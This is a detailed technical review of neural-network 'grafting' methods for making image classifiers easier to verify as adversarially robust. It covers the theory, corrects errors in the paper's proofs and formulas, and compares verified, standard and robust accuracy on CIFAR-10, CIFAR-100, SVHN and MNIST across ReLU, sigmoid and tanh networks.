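In both networks, grafting raises the exact constant and lowers the upper bound on it, so that the two are equal. Before grafting, the bound was twice the exact constant because it was computed as if both neurons could make their worst-case contributions at the same time.

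Han and Kim's proof uses the quantity in the last row, which rises in the toy network. Their rule for adding widths does not account for the neurons sharing an input, and by that rule the width would have fallen. A verifier that tracks the shared input gets a range of −0.15 to 1.1 for the original network and a wider one, 0.4 to 2.0, for the grafted version. Grafting still made the proof possible, because verification requires only that the lower bound be positive.

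These examples do not show that grafting usually raises the exact constant. Grafting may well lower it, because trained lines tend to be flat. But exact methods cannot handle networks anywhere near the size of ConvBig, so experiments at that size cannot directly show whether it does.

### When does grafting tighten a computed bound?

The lemma holds for the derivative-based bound if the grafted neuron's slope, a, is between 0 and 1. The bound already allows an unstable ReLU to have any derivative in that range, so fixing the derivative at a cannot raise the maximum. Han and Kim's upper limit of 1 on the slope is therefore correct for this bound, as long as the slope is also nonnegative.

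This argument assumes that later neurons do not become harder to analyse. A graft can shift a later ReLU's input range so that it straddles zero. That neuron's derivative was fixed before and can now be anything from 0 to 1, which may loosen the bound again.

For bounds on the output itself, the argument needs a stricter condition. The grafted line must lie inside the relaxation, between the verifier's lower and upper lines for every z from l to u. The relaxation then already covers everything the grafted neuron can output. If the weights and the other neurons' lines stay the same, grafting cannot decrease the lower bound on f or increase the upper bound.

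A graft that narrows a neuron's interval can still loosen the bounds in later layers, because a ReLU's output range depends on where its input interval lies as well as how wide it is. Suppose a later neuron's pre-activation runs from −1 to 0.1, so its output runs from 0 to 0.1. If a graft in an earlier layer moves the pre-activation range to between 0 and 1, that range is slightly narrower, but the output now runs from 0 to 1. This can't happen if the grafted line lies inside the relaxation, because the new range must then lie within the old one.

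All the lines are straight, so checking the two ends of the interval is sufficient:

αl ≤ al + b ≤ 0 and αu ≤ au + b ≤ u.

With l = −1, u = 1 and α = 0.5, the line 0.4z fails this test because its value at z = 1 is 0.4, while the verifier's lower line is 0.5 there. The line 0.5z + 0.25 passes. The full triangle, if a verifier uses it, contains only one output at each end, 0 at z = l and u at z = u, so the only line that fits inside is its upper edge.

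A slope of at most 1 does not ensure any of this, because the line's position also depends on its intercept, and the permitted values depend on l and u. Since l and u differ from image to image, a line that lies inside the relaxation for one image may lie outside it for another. Chen and colleagues describe no constraint that would keep the trained lines inside.

### Theorem 1: which neurons to graft

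The theorem turns the analysis into a rule for choosing neurons. Let Dᵢ be the width of neuron i's computed interval and wᵢⱼ the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Han and Kim score each unstable neuron by its largest weighted interval,

sᵢ = maxⱼ |wᵢⱼ|·Dᵢ.

Let G be the k neurons with the highest scores and O any other set of k unstable neurons in the same layer. By the theorem, grafting G gives a local Lipschitz bound at least as tight as grafting O does:

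L(f_graft; G) ≤ L(f_graft; O).

The proof again replaces the Lipschitz constant with a sum of widths. For neuron j in the next layer, each neuron i that keeps its ReLU contributes |wᵢⱼ|·Dᵢ, and each grafted one contributes a·|wᵢⱼ|·Dᵢ. The revised proof added the factor a; without it, the sum was the same whichever neurons were grafted.

Han and Kim then argue by contradiction. Suppose that grafting O gave a smaller sum than grafting G. If all the lines have the same slope, below 1, the terms shared by the two sums cancel, and the neurons found only in O must have a larger total of |wᵢⱼ|·Dᵢ than those found only in G. This contradicts the choice of G, which contains the neurons with the largest terms. The paper prints the inequality between these totals backwards, which gives no contradiction, but the error is easy to fix.

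A harder problem is that "the largest terms" can be different neurons for each j. The score keeps only a neuron's single largest connection, so the ranking need not minimise the sum for every neuron in the next layer. Suppose three unstable neurons A, B and C feed two neurons P and Q:

| Neuron | Weighted interval into P | Weighted interval into Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
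| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Before grafting, the sums are 5 for P and 8 for Q. If the budget allows one graft, the rule picks A. With a slope of 0.4, grafting A lowers the sum for P to 2 and leaves Q at 8. Grafting B instead would leave P at 5 and lower Q to 5.6. The layer's Lipschitz bound is the larger sum divided by 2ε, so it is 8/(2ε) with the rule's choice and 5.6/(2ε) with the alternative. The theorem is therefore false as stated, even for computed widths.

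It does hold when the next layer has only one neuron. This happens at the last hidden layer if the verifier compares the correct class with a single rival, because the only sum is then the one for f. In earlier layers, especially convolutional ones, each neuron takes input from its own patch of the previous layer, so one ranking has to work for thousands of different sums.

The proof also uses Dᵢ for two different quantities. A grafted neuron's output spans a times the width of its pre-activation interval, whereas a relaxed ReLU's output spans u − αl. To save computation, Han and Kim treat the pre-activation bounds as rough bounds on the output. This can distort the ranking of neurons with lopsided limits. With equal weights, a neuron with limits of −5 and 0.1 scores 5.1, while one with limits of −1 and 1 scores 2. Yet the first neuron's largest relaxation gap is only about 0.1, compared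 with 0.5 for the second, and a line with slope 0.4 would widen the first neuron's output range.

Finally, the theorem compares two versions of a network that have the same weights and, once the proof is repaired, the same slope on every line. These conditions hold only at the moment of grafting, when every line starts with a slope of 0.4. Fine-tuning then changes the slopes, intercepts and weights, which also changes the pre-activation bounds of every later layer. A set of neurons that gives the tighter bound before fine-tuning may give the looser one afterwards, so even a correct version of the theorem could not guarantee that the fine-tuned network is easier to verify.

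## Does choosing neurons by their effect on the Lipschitz constant work better?

Han and Kim used their theory to design a new selection rule, and added a new training loss. They compared both with the 2022 method on the same six combinations of network and dataset, with the same values of ε. The new rule raised verified accuracy on five of the six, in one case from 9.40% to 32.30%. It is much less clear that the Lipschitz constant explains the improvement, because on the one network where Han and Kim checked, grafting the lowest-scoring neurons worked almost as well as grafting the highest-scoring ones.

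### Selecting neurons from the last layer backwards

The weighted interval score multiplies the width of a neuron's pre-activation interval by the size of an outgoing weight, and keeps the largest product. The working version differs from the one in the theorem in two ways. It takes the largest product over all the calibration images (the training images used to compute bounds), so a single image can determine a neuron's score. It also counts only the weights that lead to neurons already selected in the next layer, so the selection has to start at the end of the network:

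1. In the last hidden layer, select the 80% of neurons that are most often unstable.
2. Move back one layer and score each neuron by its connections to the selected neurons.
3. Take the 80% of this layer's neurons that are most often unstable, and select the 15% of them with the highest scores.
4. Fill the rest of the layer's grafting budget with the neurons that are most often unstable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the first layer is done.

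Suppose a neuron's limits are −1 and 1, and it has a weight of 0.5 to a selected neuron and a weight of 3 to an unselected one. Its score counts only the connection to the selected neuron, so it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the larger weight would give 3 × 2 = 6. Ignoring the larger weight is questionable because the verifier still has to relax the unselected neuron if it is an unstable ReLU, and the relaxation error depends on that neuron's interval, which the large weight widens. A grafted neuron, by contrast, passes on the errors in its inputs but adds none of its own. Theorem 1 uses the largest product over all connections, so it does not support counting only those to selected neurons.

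The score also determines fewer grafts than the method's name suggests. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, half of which are to be grafted, step 3 selects 120 neurons from a pool of 800, and step 4 selects the other 380 by instability alone. If the scores were unrelated to instability, about 75 of the 120 would be among the 500 most unstable neurons anyway, so the score would change only about 45 of the 500 choices.

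Two other changes from the 2022 rule may matter more. Chen and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together, which concentrated the grafts in a few layers, whereas Han and Kim select neurons within each layer. Han and Kim also leave out the significance score, so their rule does not protect neurons that the classifier relies on.

### The slope loss

Grafting leaves many ReLUs in place, some of them unstable. Han and Kim add a penalty called the slope loss to make these stable during training. It has the same purpose as the ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, but it depends on a slope s instead of the product l·u. Here s is most naturally read as the slope of the verifier's upper line, u/(u − l), which is close to 1 if most of the neuron's interval is positive, close to 0 if most of it is negative, and 1/2 if the interval is centred on zero.

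Han and Kim describe the loss as pushing slopes away from 1/2, so that each neuron moves towards the nearer stable state. The formula they print does something else:

1 − tanh(k(1 − s)²).

With their default of k = 2, the penalty is 0.04 at s = 0, 0.54 at s = 1/2 and 1 at s = 1. Training can lower it only by reducing s, so it would push every unstable neuron towards being switched off, including neurons that are active for almost all permitted inputs. A formula that fits the description is

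1 − tanh(k(1 − 2s)²),

which peaks at s = 1/2 and falls to 0.04 at both ends. The printed version may simply be missing a 2.

The formula used in the experiments matters because too many switched-off neurons can lower accuracy, as with certified training. Readers could tell which formula was used from separate counts of active and inactive stable neurons, but not from the unstable neuron ratio, which both formulas should lower.

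With either formula, the slope loss has an advantage over the ReLU stability loss for neurons with wide intervals. Doubling the limits from −3 and 1 to −6 and 2 leaves s at 1/4 and only halves the gradient with respect to the limits. In the stability loss, the same change takes the argument of tanh from −2 to −11, and the gradient practically vanishes.

### Results with the new selection rule

Han and Kim retrained the networks, including those for the 2022 rule, and kept the 2022 test images and time limit. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, without the slope loss. All figures except the times are percentages.

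| Network | Selection rule | SA | RA | VA | UNR | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | No grafting | 86.76 | 73.98 | 1.50 | 17.75 | 121.61 |
| | 2022 | 77.73 | 61.52 | 35.30 | 5.99 | 135.17 |
| | 2025 | 74.31 | 58.33 | 46.20 | 5.57 | 65.06 |
| CNN-B | No grafting | 80.13 | 63.00 | 36.70 | 16.74 | 133.64 |
| | 2022 | 73.49 | 57.40 | 48.10 | 5.44 | 51.57 |
| | 2025 | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.60 | 5.08 | 29.44 |
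| ConvHuge | No grafting | 89.56 | 74.06 | 0.20 | 17.32 | 159.80 |
| | 2022 | 78.65 | 62.17 | 9.40 | 9.21 | 270.49 |
| | 2025 | 79.62 | 62.62 | 32.30 | 8.80 | 182.30 |

The strongest evidence for the new rule comes from ConvHuge. Verified accuracy rose by 22.9 points, and standard and robust accuracy also rose slightly, so the gain did not come from trading accuracy for easier proofs. The share of unstable neurons hardly changed, which fits Han and Kim's view that the size of the relaxation errors matters more than the number of neurons that cause them.

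On ConvBig, verified accuracy rose by 10.9 points, but standard accuracy fell by 3.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.2. Much of that loss may come from leaving out the significance score, since dropping it from the 2022 rule caused similar losses on the same network. Dropping it barely changed verified accuracy, however, so the 10.9-point gain must come from either the new score or the layer-by-layer selection.

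Verified accuracy rose by 3.5 points, or 35 images, on CNN-B, with almost no loss in accuracy. Verified accuracy also rose by 4.8 points on ResNet-4B and by 5.9 points for ConvBig on SVHN. For ConvBig on MNIST it fell by 9.8 points, while the unstable neuron ratio rose by 2.73 points and the average time by 28.69 seconds. Averaged over all six comparisons, the new rule lowered standard accuracy by 0.75 points and robust accuracy by 1.22 points.

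### How the re-run differs from the 2022 results

The gain on ConvHuge depends on a weak result for the 2022 rule, which had reached a verified accuracy of 28.30% in the original paper. Chen and colleagues' results at two grafting ratios give some idea of where the difference comes from:

| Network | Measure | 2022 paper, 30% grafted | 2022 paper, 50% grafted | Re-run of the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
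| ConvBig | VA | 27.30 | 39.12 | 35.30 |
| | SA | 71.97 | 62.23 | 77.73 |
| CNN-B | VA | 49.00 | 50.40 | 48.10 |
| | SA | 77.10 | 74.08 | 73.49 |
| ConvHuge | VA | out of memory | 28.30 | 9.40 |
| | SA | 90.19 | 62.62 | 78.65 |

A grafting ratio between 30% and 50% could explain the re-run's results on ConvHuge. Its standard accuracy lies between the original results at those two ratios, and 9.21% of its neurons were still unstable, compared with 4.41% in the original at 50%. But the ratio cannot fully explain the results on ConvBig, where the re-run has higher verified and standard accuracy than the original at 30%. The re-run's ungrafted ConvBig network was more accurate under attack than the original one, at 73.98% compared with 68.10%, so the grafting probably began from a better network.

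Against the published 2022 figures, the new rule's lead in verified accuracy on ConvHuge shrinks from 22.9 points to 4.0, but its standard accuracy is 17 points higher. Chen and colleagues had reached the same verified accuracy of 32.30% only by grafting 80% of the neurons, which left a standard accuracy of 40.80%. On ConvBig, the new rule is ahead by 7.1 points in verified accuracy and 12.1 in standard accuracy. On CNN-B, it is ahead by 1.2 points in verified accuracy and behind by 0.9 in standard accuracy, which amounts to a tie. The new rule keeps its advantage on the two larger networks, though part of its lead on ConvBig may come from the better starting network.

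Some baselines changed as well. In 2022, the verifier ran out of graphics memory on the ungrafted ConvHuge. Han and Kim could run it with the same amount of memory, but it proved robustness for only two images in 1,000. For ConvBig's baseline on CIFAR-10, the unstable neuron ratio of 17.75% and average time of 121.61 seconds are identical to the 2022 figures, although all three accuracies differ. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to have average times that match to a hundredth of a second, so Han and Kim probably copied these two numbers from the earlier paper.

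The largest discrepancy is on MNIST, where the ungrafted ConvBig's verified accuracy was 0.10% in 2022 but 92.10% in the re-run. Standard and robust accuracy were almost the same in both papers, but 17.78% of the neurons were unstable in the newer network, compared with 31.27% in the older one. A newer version of the verifier may also have helped. Either way, most of grafting's large gain on MNIST in 2022 depended on a starting network that was unusually hard to verify.

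### Results with the slope loss

Han and Kim then compared their full method, which includes the slope loss, against the 2022 rule with the ReLU stability loss. They also used an ℓ1 penalty and pruned 30% of the weights to make the networks sparser.

| Network and dataset | VA, no grafting | VA, 2022 rule + stability loss | VA, 2025 rule + slope loss | SA, no grafting | SA, 2022 rule + stability loss | SA, 2025 rule + slope loss |
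|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 41.30 | 50.60 | 86.76 | 77.04 | 69.39 |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 36.70 | 49.00 | 52.00 | 80.13 | 71.89 | 71.09 |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 25.50 | 51.40 | 89.56 | 75.50 | 68.86 |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 37.40 | 43.60 | 77.80 | 67.43 | 65.30 |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 13.30 | 60.00 | 68.00 | 88.76 | 89.03 | 88.34 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 92.10 | 95.30 | 81.80 | 99.19 | 99.30 | 97.65 |

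The clearest success was on SVHN. Compared with the ungrafted network, the full method raised verified accuracy by 54.7 points and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.4. Robust accuracy rose slightly, from 73.88% to 74.68%. In 2022, grafting half of ConvBig had lowered standard accuracy on SVHN by 11 points and reached a verified accuracy of 57.80%.

On CIFAR-10, ConvBig, CNN-B and ConvHuge all reached a verified accuracy of 50% to 52% and a standard accuracy of about 70%. ConvHuge improved greatly but still did slightly worse than the much smaller CNN-B on both measures. CNN-B gained little from the slope loss and the sparser weights. Without them, its verified accuracy was already 51.60%, and its standard accuracy was two points higher.

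Han and Kim also verified this CNN-B on all 10,000 test images. Verified accuracy was 51.44%, compared with 52.00% on the first 1,000, so the smaller sample gave a good estimate for this network. The network's true robustness on the full set lies between its verified accuracy and its robust accuracy of 56.44%, a range of five percentage points.

The full method failed on MNIST. It left only 0.25% of the neurons unstable, which Han and Kim call "a nearly complete stabilization", but verified accuracy was 13.5 points lower than with the 2022 rule and 10.3 points lower than with no grafting. Robust accuracy fell from 97.39% to 86.65%. The grafted network can therefore be robust on at most 86.65% of the test images, whereas the verifier had proved the ungrafted network robust on 92.10% of the first 1,000. This difference is too large to be explained by the choice of images, so grafting with the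 slope loss definitely made the network less robust.

One likely reason is that there was little to gain. The ungrafted network's verified accuracy was only 5.3 points below its robust accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could have proved few more inputs robust. But every ReLU that the method replaced or stabilised risked making the network worse.

### Separating the rule from the loss

Han and Kim tested each selection rule with each loss on ConvBig for CIFAR-10 to see how much each change contributed. They kept the ℓ1 penalty and the weight pruning, and did not train the slopes of the grafted lines.

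| Selection rule | Loss | RA | VA | UNR | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ReLU stability | 61.60% | 41.30% | 6.73% | 104.15 |
| 2022 | Slope | 60.52% | 45.40% | 4.60% | 76.03 |
| 2025 | ReLU stability | 56.71% | 49.70% | 5.83% | 37.95 |
| 2025 | Slope | 55.88% | 50.60% | 2.94% | 26.50 |

Changing the selection rule made a larger difference than changing the loss. The new rule raised verified accuracy by 8.4 points with the stability loss and by 5.2 with the slope loss. Switching from the stability loss to the slope loss added 4.1 points with the 2022 rule but only 0.9 points, or nine images, with the new rule.

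In the two middle rows, the new rule with the stability loss left more unstable neurons than the old rule with the slope loss, yet its verified accuracy was 4.3 points higher and the verifier took half as long. Choosing between these two networks only by their number of unstable neurons would therefore have selected the worse one.

Changing the rule also lowered standard accuracy more than changing the loss did. When Han and Kim changed the rule but kept the stability loss, standard accuracy fell from 77.04% to 71.55%. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 69.14% (the main comparison gives 69.39% for what seems to be the same network). Together, the two changes raised verified accuracy by 9.3 points but lowered standard accuracy by nearly eight points and robust accuracy by 5.7. The true share of robust images was between 41.30% and 61.60% before the changes and between 50.60% and 55.88%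 after them, so the network may have become either more robust or less robust.

The weight on the slope loss, which Han and Kim set to 5 × 10⁻⁵ by default, gives some control over this compromise. Doubling the weight lowered verified accuracy to 47.60% and standard accuracy to 66.95%. Reducing it to a fifth of the default gave 48.50% verified and 71.09% standard accuracy. The default is a reasonable choice for ConvBig, though part of its advantage could be chance.

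The new rule's lead was also smaller when ConvBig started from FGSM-MEP or FGSM-PCO training. With FGSM-MEP, its verified accuracy was 1.3 points higher than the 2022 rule's, and its standard accuracy was 3.5 points lower. With FGSM-PCO, its verified accuracy was 2.3 points higher, but its standard accuracy was 7.3 points lower and its robust accuracy 7.8 points lower, a trade-off few users would accept. The 2022 rule did better from both starting points than in the main comparison, so the new rule's large lead there may be partly because the starting network suited the 2022 rule badly.

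### Does the score itself matter?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the weighted interval score, because the new rule also selects neurons layer by layer and ignores significance. Han and Kim tested the score more directly on CNN-B by grafting the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest, then computing the local Lipschitz constant of each finished network. In another variant, they scored neurons by their average sensitivity instead of their largest.

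| CNN-B network | Local Lipschitz constant | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 65.95 | 36.70% |
| Certified training | 20.82 | 49.50% |
| Grafted, average sensitivity | 23.60 | 50.20% |
| Grafted, lowest scores | 17.49 | 51.70% |
| Grafted, highest scores | 16.63 | 52.00% |

Han and Kim write that the last two rows agree with Theorem 1, since grafting the highest-scoring neurons gives the smaller Lipschitz constant. But the effect is tiny. Compared with adversarial training alone, the full method lowered the constant by 49.3, while grafting the lowest-scoring neurons lowered it by 48.5. Verified accuracy differed between the two by three images out of 1,000.

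The variant with average sensitivity makes the difference even harder to interpret. It gave a clearly larger constant than deliberately choosing the lowest-scoring neurons, although a rough version of the score should do better than that. Either ranking by the average works worse than reversing the intended ranking, or the constant varies by several units for reasons unrelated to the score, such as chance differences in training. If it does vary that much, a gap of 0.86 between single networks is too small to interpret.

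The algorithm may explain why the effect was small. If the test changed only step 3, most of the grafted neurons were the same in both networks, because they were selected for their instability. Both networks presumably also had the slope loss and the sparser weights. On ConvBig, changing the share of neurons selected by score also made little difference. Selecting 10%, 15% or 20% of the pool this way gave verified accuracies of 51.30%, 50.60% and 51.70%, and changing the size of the pool from 80% to 70% or 90% made no larger difference. Han and Kim's default gave the lowest accuracy of the five settings, though by no more than 11 images.

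A more convincing test would use ConvHuge, where the new rule gained the most. It would keep the layer-by-layer selection but choose every neuron by instability alone, then compare the result with the full rule over several training runs. If verified accuracy stayed near 32%, the score would be unnecessary.

The fall in the constant from 65.95 to 16.63 is much too big to be noise. But both figures are computed upper bounds, so part of the fall may only mean that the network became easier to analyse. The constant also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by four would divide its Lipschitz constant by four without changing any predictions. The verified accuracies are therefore better evidence than the constants.

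### Publication status

Han and Kim probably wrote the paper for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, because the paper's statement on the use of language models cites that conference's policy. Neither Han's CV nor his *publications* page records an acceptance at any venue. The CV, dated December (Han, 2025), lists the work as under review without naming a venue, but it predates the end of the conference's selection, which was complete by the end of March according to ICLR (2026) in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*. The *publications* page is undated and lists the work only as a preprint.

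For now the work is best treated as a preprint. A careful reviewer could catch the apparently misprinted loss, the reversed inequality in the proof of Theorem 1 and the baseline figures that match the 2022 paper. These errors do not invalidate the measured gains on ConvHuge or SVHN, but they are a good reason to want another group to reproduce those gains.

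## Does grafting carry over to larger perturbations, other activations and harder datasets?

Nearly all the results so far come from ReLU networks that sort images into ten classes, and on colour images each pixel could change by only two brightness levels. Chen and colleagues, and Han and Kim, also ran a few experiments outside these conditions. Grafting raised verified accuracy in all of them, with gains ranging from under one point to 43 points.

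### Perturbations four times as large

Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 makes more neurons unstable because it widens their pre-activation intervals. In the first layer, a neuron's limits are z₀ − ε‖w‖₁ and z₀ + ε‖w‖₁, where z₀ is its pre-activation for the unperturbed image and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If z₀ = 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ = 20, the neuron is stable at 2/255, where the limits are 0.34 and 0.66, but unstable at 8/255, where they are −0.13 and 1.13.

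For neurons that were already unstable, the interval becomes four times as wide, and the largest gap between the ReLU and the verifier's upper line grows at least fourfold. Later layers receive these errors as well as the wider inputs, so their intervals tend to grow even more.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of CNN-B for ε = 8/255 and found 37.44% of its neurons unstable, compared with 15.85% in the version for 2/255. CNN-B is apparently the only network that either group tested at 8/255. These are its results at that radius, in percentages except for the times.

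| Version of CNN-B | UNR | VA | SA | RA | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grafting | 37.44 | 0.30 | 66.47 | 34.23 | 300.88 |
| 2022 rule, 30% grafted | 17.47 | 1.10 | 64.46 | 32.83 | 294.55 |
| 2022 rule, 50% grafted | 12.35 | 4.70 | 58.87 | 31.34 | 257.59 |
| 2022 rule, 80% grafted | 4.93 | 14.90 | 46.76 | 27.25 | 112.11 |
| 2025 rule | 14.27 | 15.70 | 52.89 | 29.51 | 126.69 |
| 2025 rule + slope loss | 3.71 | 21.40 | 49.81 | 29.62 | 56.85 |

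Grafting half of the neurons gave a verified accuracy of only 4.70%. That was still better than pruning half of the activations, which gave at most 0.90%, or grafting a random half, which gave 2.00%.

This result was poor even though only 12.35% of neurons were unstable, a smaller share than in the ungrafted CNN-B at 2/255, which had a verified accuracy of 37.40%. Verified accuracy was lower partly because fewer images are robust to larger perturbations. But it was also only 15% of robust accuracy, compared with 60% for the ungrafted network at 2/255. The remaining unstable neurons evidently cause larger errors, as their wider intervals would suggest.

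At ε = 8/255, grafting 80% of the neurons raised verified accuracy to 14.90% but reduced standard accuracy from 66.47% to 46.76%. The same step had lowered verified accuracy at ε = 2/255, where much less was left to verify, so the best grafting ratio depends on ε.

Han and Kim compare their results only with the 2022 figure for 50% grafting, and conclude that the older method gains very little at this radius. The 2022 figure for 80% grafting is a closer match. Without the slope loss, Han and Kim's verified accuracy is less than a point above that figure, and the new rule's advantage is mainly six points of standard accuracy. They also took the older method's figures from the 2022 paper instead of re-running it, and they don't report how their own CNN-B performed before grafting, so some of the difference may come from the starting network.

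The slope loss, which penalises unstable neurons during training, raised CNN-B's verified accuracy by 5.7 points at 8/255, compared with 0.4 at 2/255. The larger gain makes sense, because without the loss 14.27% of the neurons were still unstable. Xiao and colleagues had reached a similar verified accuracy at 8/255 with their ReLU stability loss, on a different network. Grafting with the slope loss gave a standard accuracy about nine points higher than theirs, but the grafted network still misclassified half of the unperturbed images.

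### Activations with no straight piece

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has the same S-shape as tanh but rises from 0 to 1. Neither function has a straight piece, so the definition of an unstable neuron does not apply to them. Any interval of inputs, however narrow, leaves a gap between the verifier's lower and upper lines.

The size of that gap can replace the yes-or-no definition. Zhou and colleagues give priority to the neurons with the largest relaxation error, and note that for ReLUs these are typically the unstable ones. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, measure the area between the two lines from l to u. A simpler measure is the vertical distance between the closest pair of parallel lines that enclose the curve:

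| Pre-activation interval | Gap for ReLU | Gap for tanh |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

A ReLU has a gap only if its interval contains zero. Tanh is almost straight near zero and almost flat far from it, so among the three intervals of width 1, the one from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the largest gap. Neither grafting paper explains how it scored instability in these networks. If Han and Kim kept their ReLU definition, which counts the images whose interval contains zero, the score would have favoured some neurons that caused very little error. The score would still have been of some use, because the widest intervals also tend to contain zero.

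Grafting removes a neuron's entire gap, whatever the activation. Branch and bound can also remove a ReLU's gap, but with sigmoid and tanh it can only shrink the gap, however many times it splits the interval. Splitting the interval from −2 to 2 at zero reduces the ReLU's gap from 1 to 0, but it reduces tanh's gap only from 0.40 to 0.28 in each half.

However, grafting leaves more neurons that need relaxation in these networks. Grafting half of the neurons in the ReLU version of CNN-B left only about 5% of its neurons needing relaxation. In a sigmoid network, every ungrafted neuron still needs it, although many of the relaxation gaps may be tiny.

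When Chen and colleagues grafted half of a three-layer sigmoid network for CIFAR-10, verified accuracy rose only slightly, from 38.62% to 39.46%. They don't report how this affected standard accuracy. Gradient-based pruning, which replaced half of the activations with zero, lowered verified accuracy to 35.41%. A sigmoid never outputs zero, so a trainable line may matter more here than it does for ReLUs.

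Han and Kim used CNN-B with each activation, without the slope loss and without tuning any settings:

| CNN-B on CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | SA | RA | VA | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, no grafting | 62.39% | 50.82% | 41.5% | 1.32 |
| Sigmoid, grafted | 60.38% | 48.06% | 43.1% | 2.96 |
| Tanh, no grafting | 65.59% | 52.15% | 40.2% | 10.29 |
| Tanh, grafted | 63.10% | 50.43% | 46.1% | 5.24 |

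Grafting raised verified accuracy by 1.6 points with sigmoid and 5.9 with tanh, and lowered standard accuracy by 2.0 and 2.5 points respectively. There was less to gain than with ReLUs, because the gap between robust and verified accuracy before grafting was 9 points for sigmoid and 12 for tanh, compared with 26 for the ReLU version. Grafting more than halved the gap for tanh, but 1.7 points of that narrowing came from a fall in robust accuracy.

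Chen and colleagues attribute their small gain mostly to verifiers' limited support for activations other than ReLU. The times in the table fit this explanation. On the ungrafted sigmoid network, the verifier found no proof for roughly 18% of the images that survived the attack, yet it averaged only 1.32 seconds per image. It seems to have stopped early on almost all of these images, as with the ungrafted ResNet-4B, so the figures may be weak evidence of what a thorough search could prove.

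### Newer verifiers for general activations

GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, has made a thorough search more practical. It can split an interval at any point. Before verification starts, it takes many possible intervals, finds the split of each that leaves the smallest total area between the lines, and stores the results in a lookup table. On a small network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified properties from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

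Better lines help some activations far more than others. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, pick a slope m for a line above the activation σ and then calculate the lowest safe intercept,

b(m) = max (σ(z) − mz), for z between l and u.

Every slope then gives a valid upper line, so gradient descent can search for the slope that gives the strongest guarantee. The same procedure with a minimum gives the lower line. On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, this method verified 33 of 100 images with sigmoid, the same number as the existing method, α-CROWN. With tanh, it verified 21, compared with 20 for α-CROWN. On a convolutional network with the activation z·tanh(z), the number of verified images rose from 9 to 86.

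For sigmoid and tanh, better splitting looks more promising than better lines. It could raise verified accuracy on both grafted and ungrafted networks, and nobody knows which would benefit more. A useful test would be to run GenBaB on the tanh network with and without grafting. If it closed most of the 12-point gap without grafting, there would be little reason to accept the loss of standard accuracy that grafting causes.

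GELU would also be worth testing, since neither grafting paper includes it. It is a smoothed version of the ReLU, and Kern and colleagues note that GPT, BERT and vision transformers use it. Away from zero it is nearly straight, so a GELU network, like a ReLU network, should have many neurons with almost no gap. Grafting might therefore help GELU networks more than it helps sigmoid networks.

### CIFAR-100 and other starting networks

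Han and Kim also grafted ConvBig for CIFAR-100, which they describe as a larger-scale dataset. It is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 100 classes instead of ten, though its images are no bigger. The classes are harder to tell apart, and a proof of robustness has to rule out 99 incorrect classes instead of nine.

The table gives these results and the full figures for the two ConvBig networks on CIFAR-10 that began with FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO training. In all cases ε was 2/255.

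| Starting network | Selection rule | SA | RA | VA | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No grafting | 53.28% | 36.41% | 1.80% | 127.86 |
| | 2022 | 42.27% | 31.29% | 22.20% | 85.87 |
| | 2025 | 43.50% | 32.11% | 25.50% | 42.95 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-MEP | No grafting | 80.58% | 69.74% | 2.60% | 259.47 |
| | 2022 | 73.87% | 62.52% | 44.70% | 83.30 |
| | 2025 | 70.42% | 58.97% | 46.00% | 67.31 |
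| CIFAR-10, FGSM-PCO | No grafting | 81.65% | 69.26% | 5.10% | 277.51 |
| | 2022 | 74.07% | 61.35% | 40.90% | 96.51 |
| | 2025 | 66.82% | 53.57% | 43.20% | 65.28 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule raised verified accuracy from 1.8% to 25.5% but lowered standard accuracy by nearly a fifth, from 53.28% to 43.5%. The network's true robustness lay between about 25.5% and 32.1% after grafting, compared with 1.8% to 36.4% before. As with CIFAR-10, grafting made robustness much easier to prove but may have reduced it.

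The new rule beat the 2022 rule on all four measures, which it did not do when ConvBig was trained on CIFAR-10. However, its lead in verified accuracy is only 3.3 points and comes from a single pair of networks.

The FGSM-MEP results show how much the initial training matters. With the 2022 rule, ConvBig's verified accuracy was 9.4 points higher when grafting started from the FGSM-MEP network than when it started from the network Han and Kim trained with GradAlign. This gain is nearly as large as the one from using the new selection rule on the GradAlign network. Robust accuracy was also a point higher, but standard accuracy was about four points lower. Someone who wants a verifiable network might therefore gain as much from trying several training methods as from refining the choice of neurons.

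### ImageNet, transformers and control tasks

There appear to be no published grafting results for ImageNet-scale networks, transformers or control tasks. Each would raise a different problem.

For ImageNet, one obstacle is the computation needed to choose neurons. The method needs pre-activation bounds for every neuron on thousands of images, and Han and Kim already limited themselves to 2,000 images for ConvHuge to save computation. Zhou and colleagues tested their verifier on datasets no larger than TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where they verified 144 of 200 properties without altering the networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson aim for the full ImageNet with an architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does, so it needs no search over unstable neurons.

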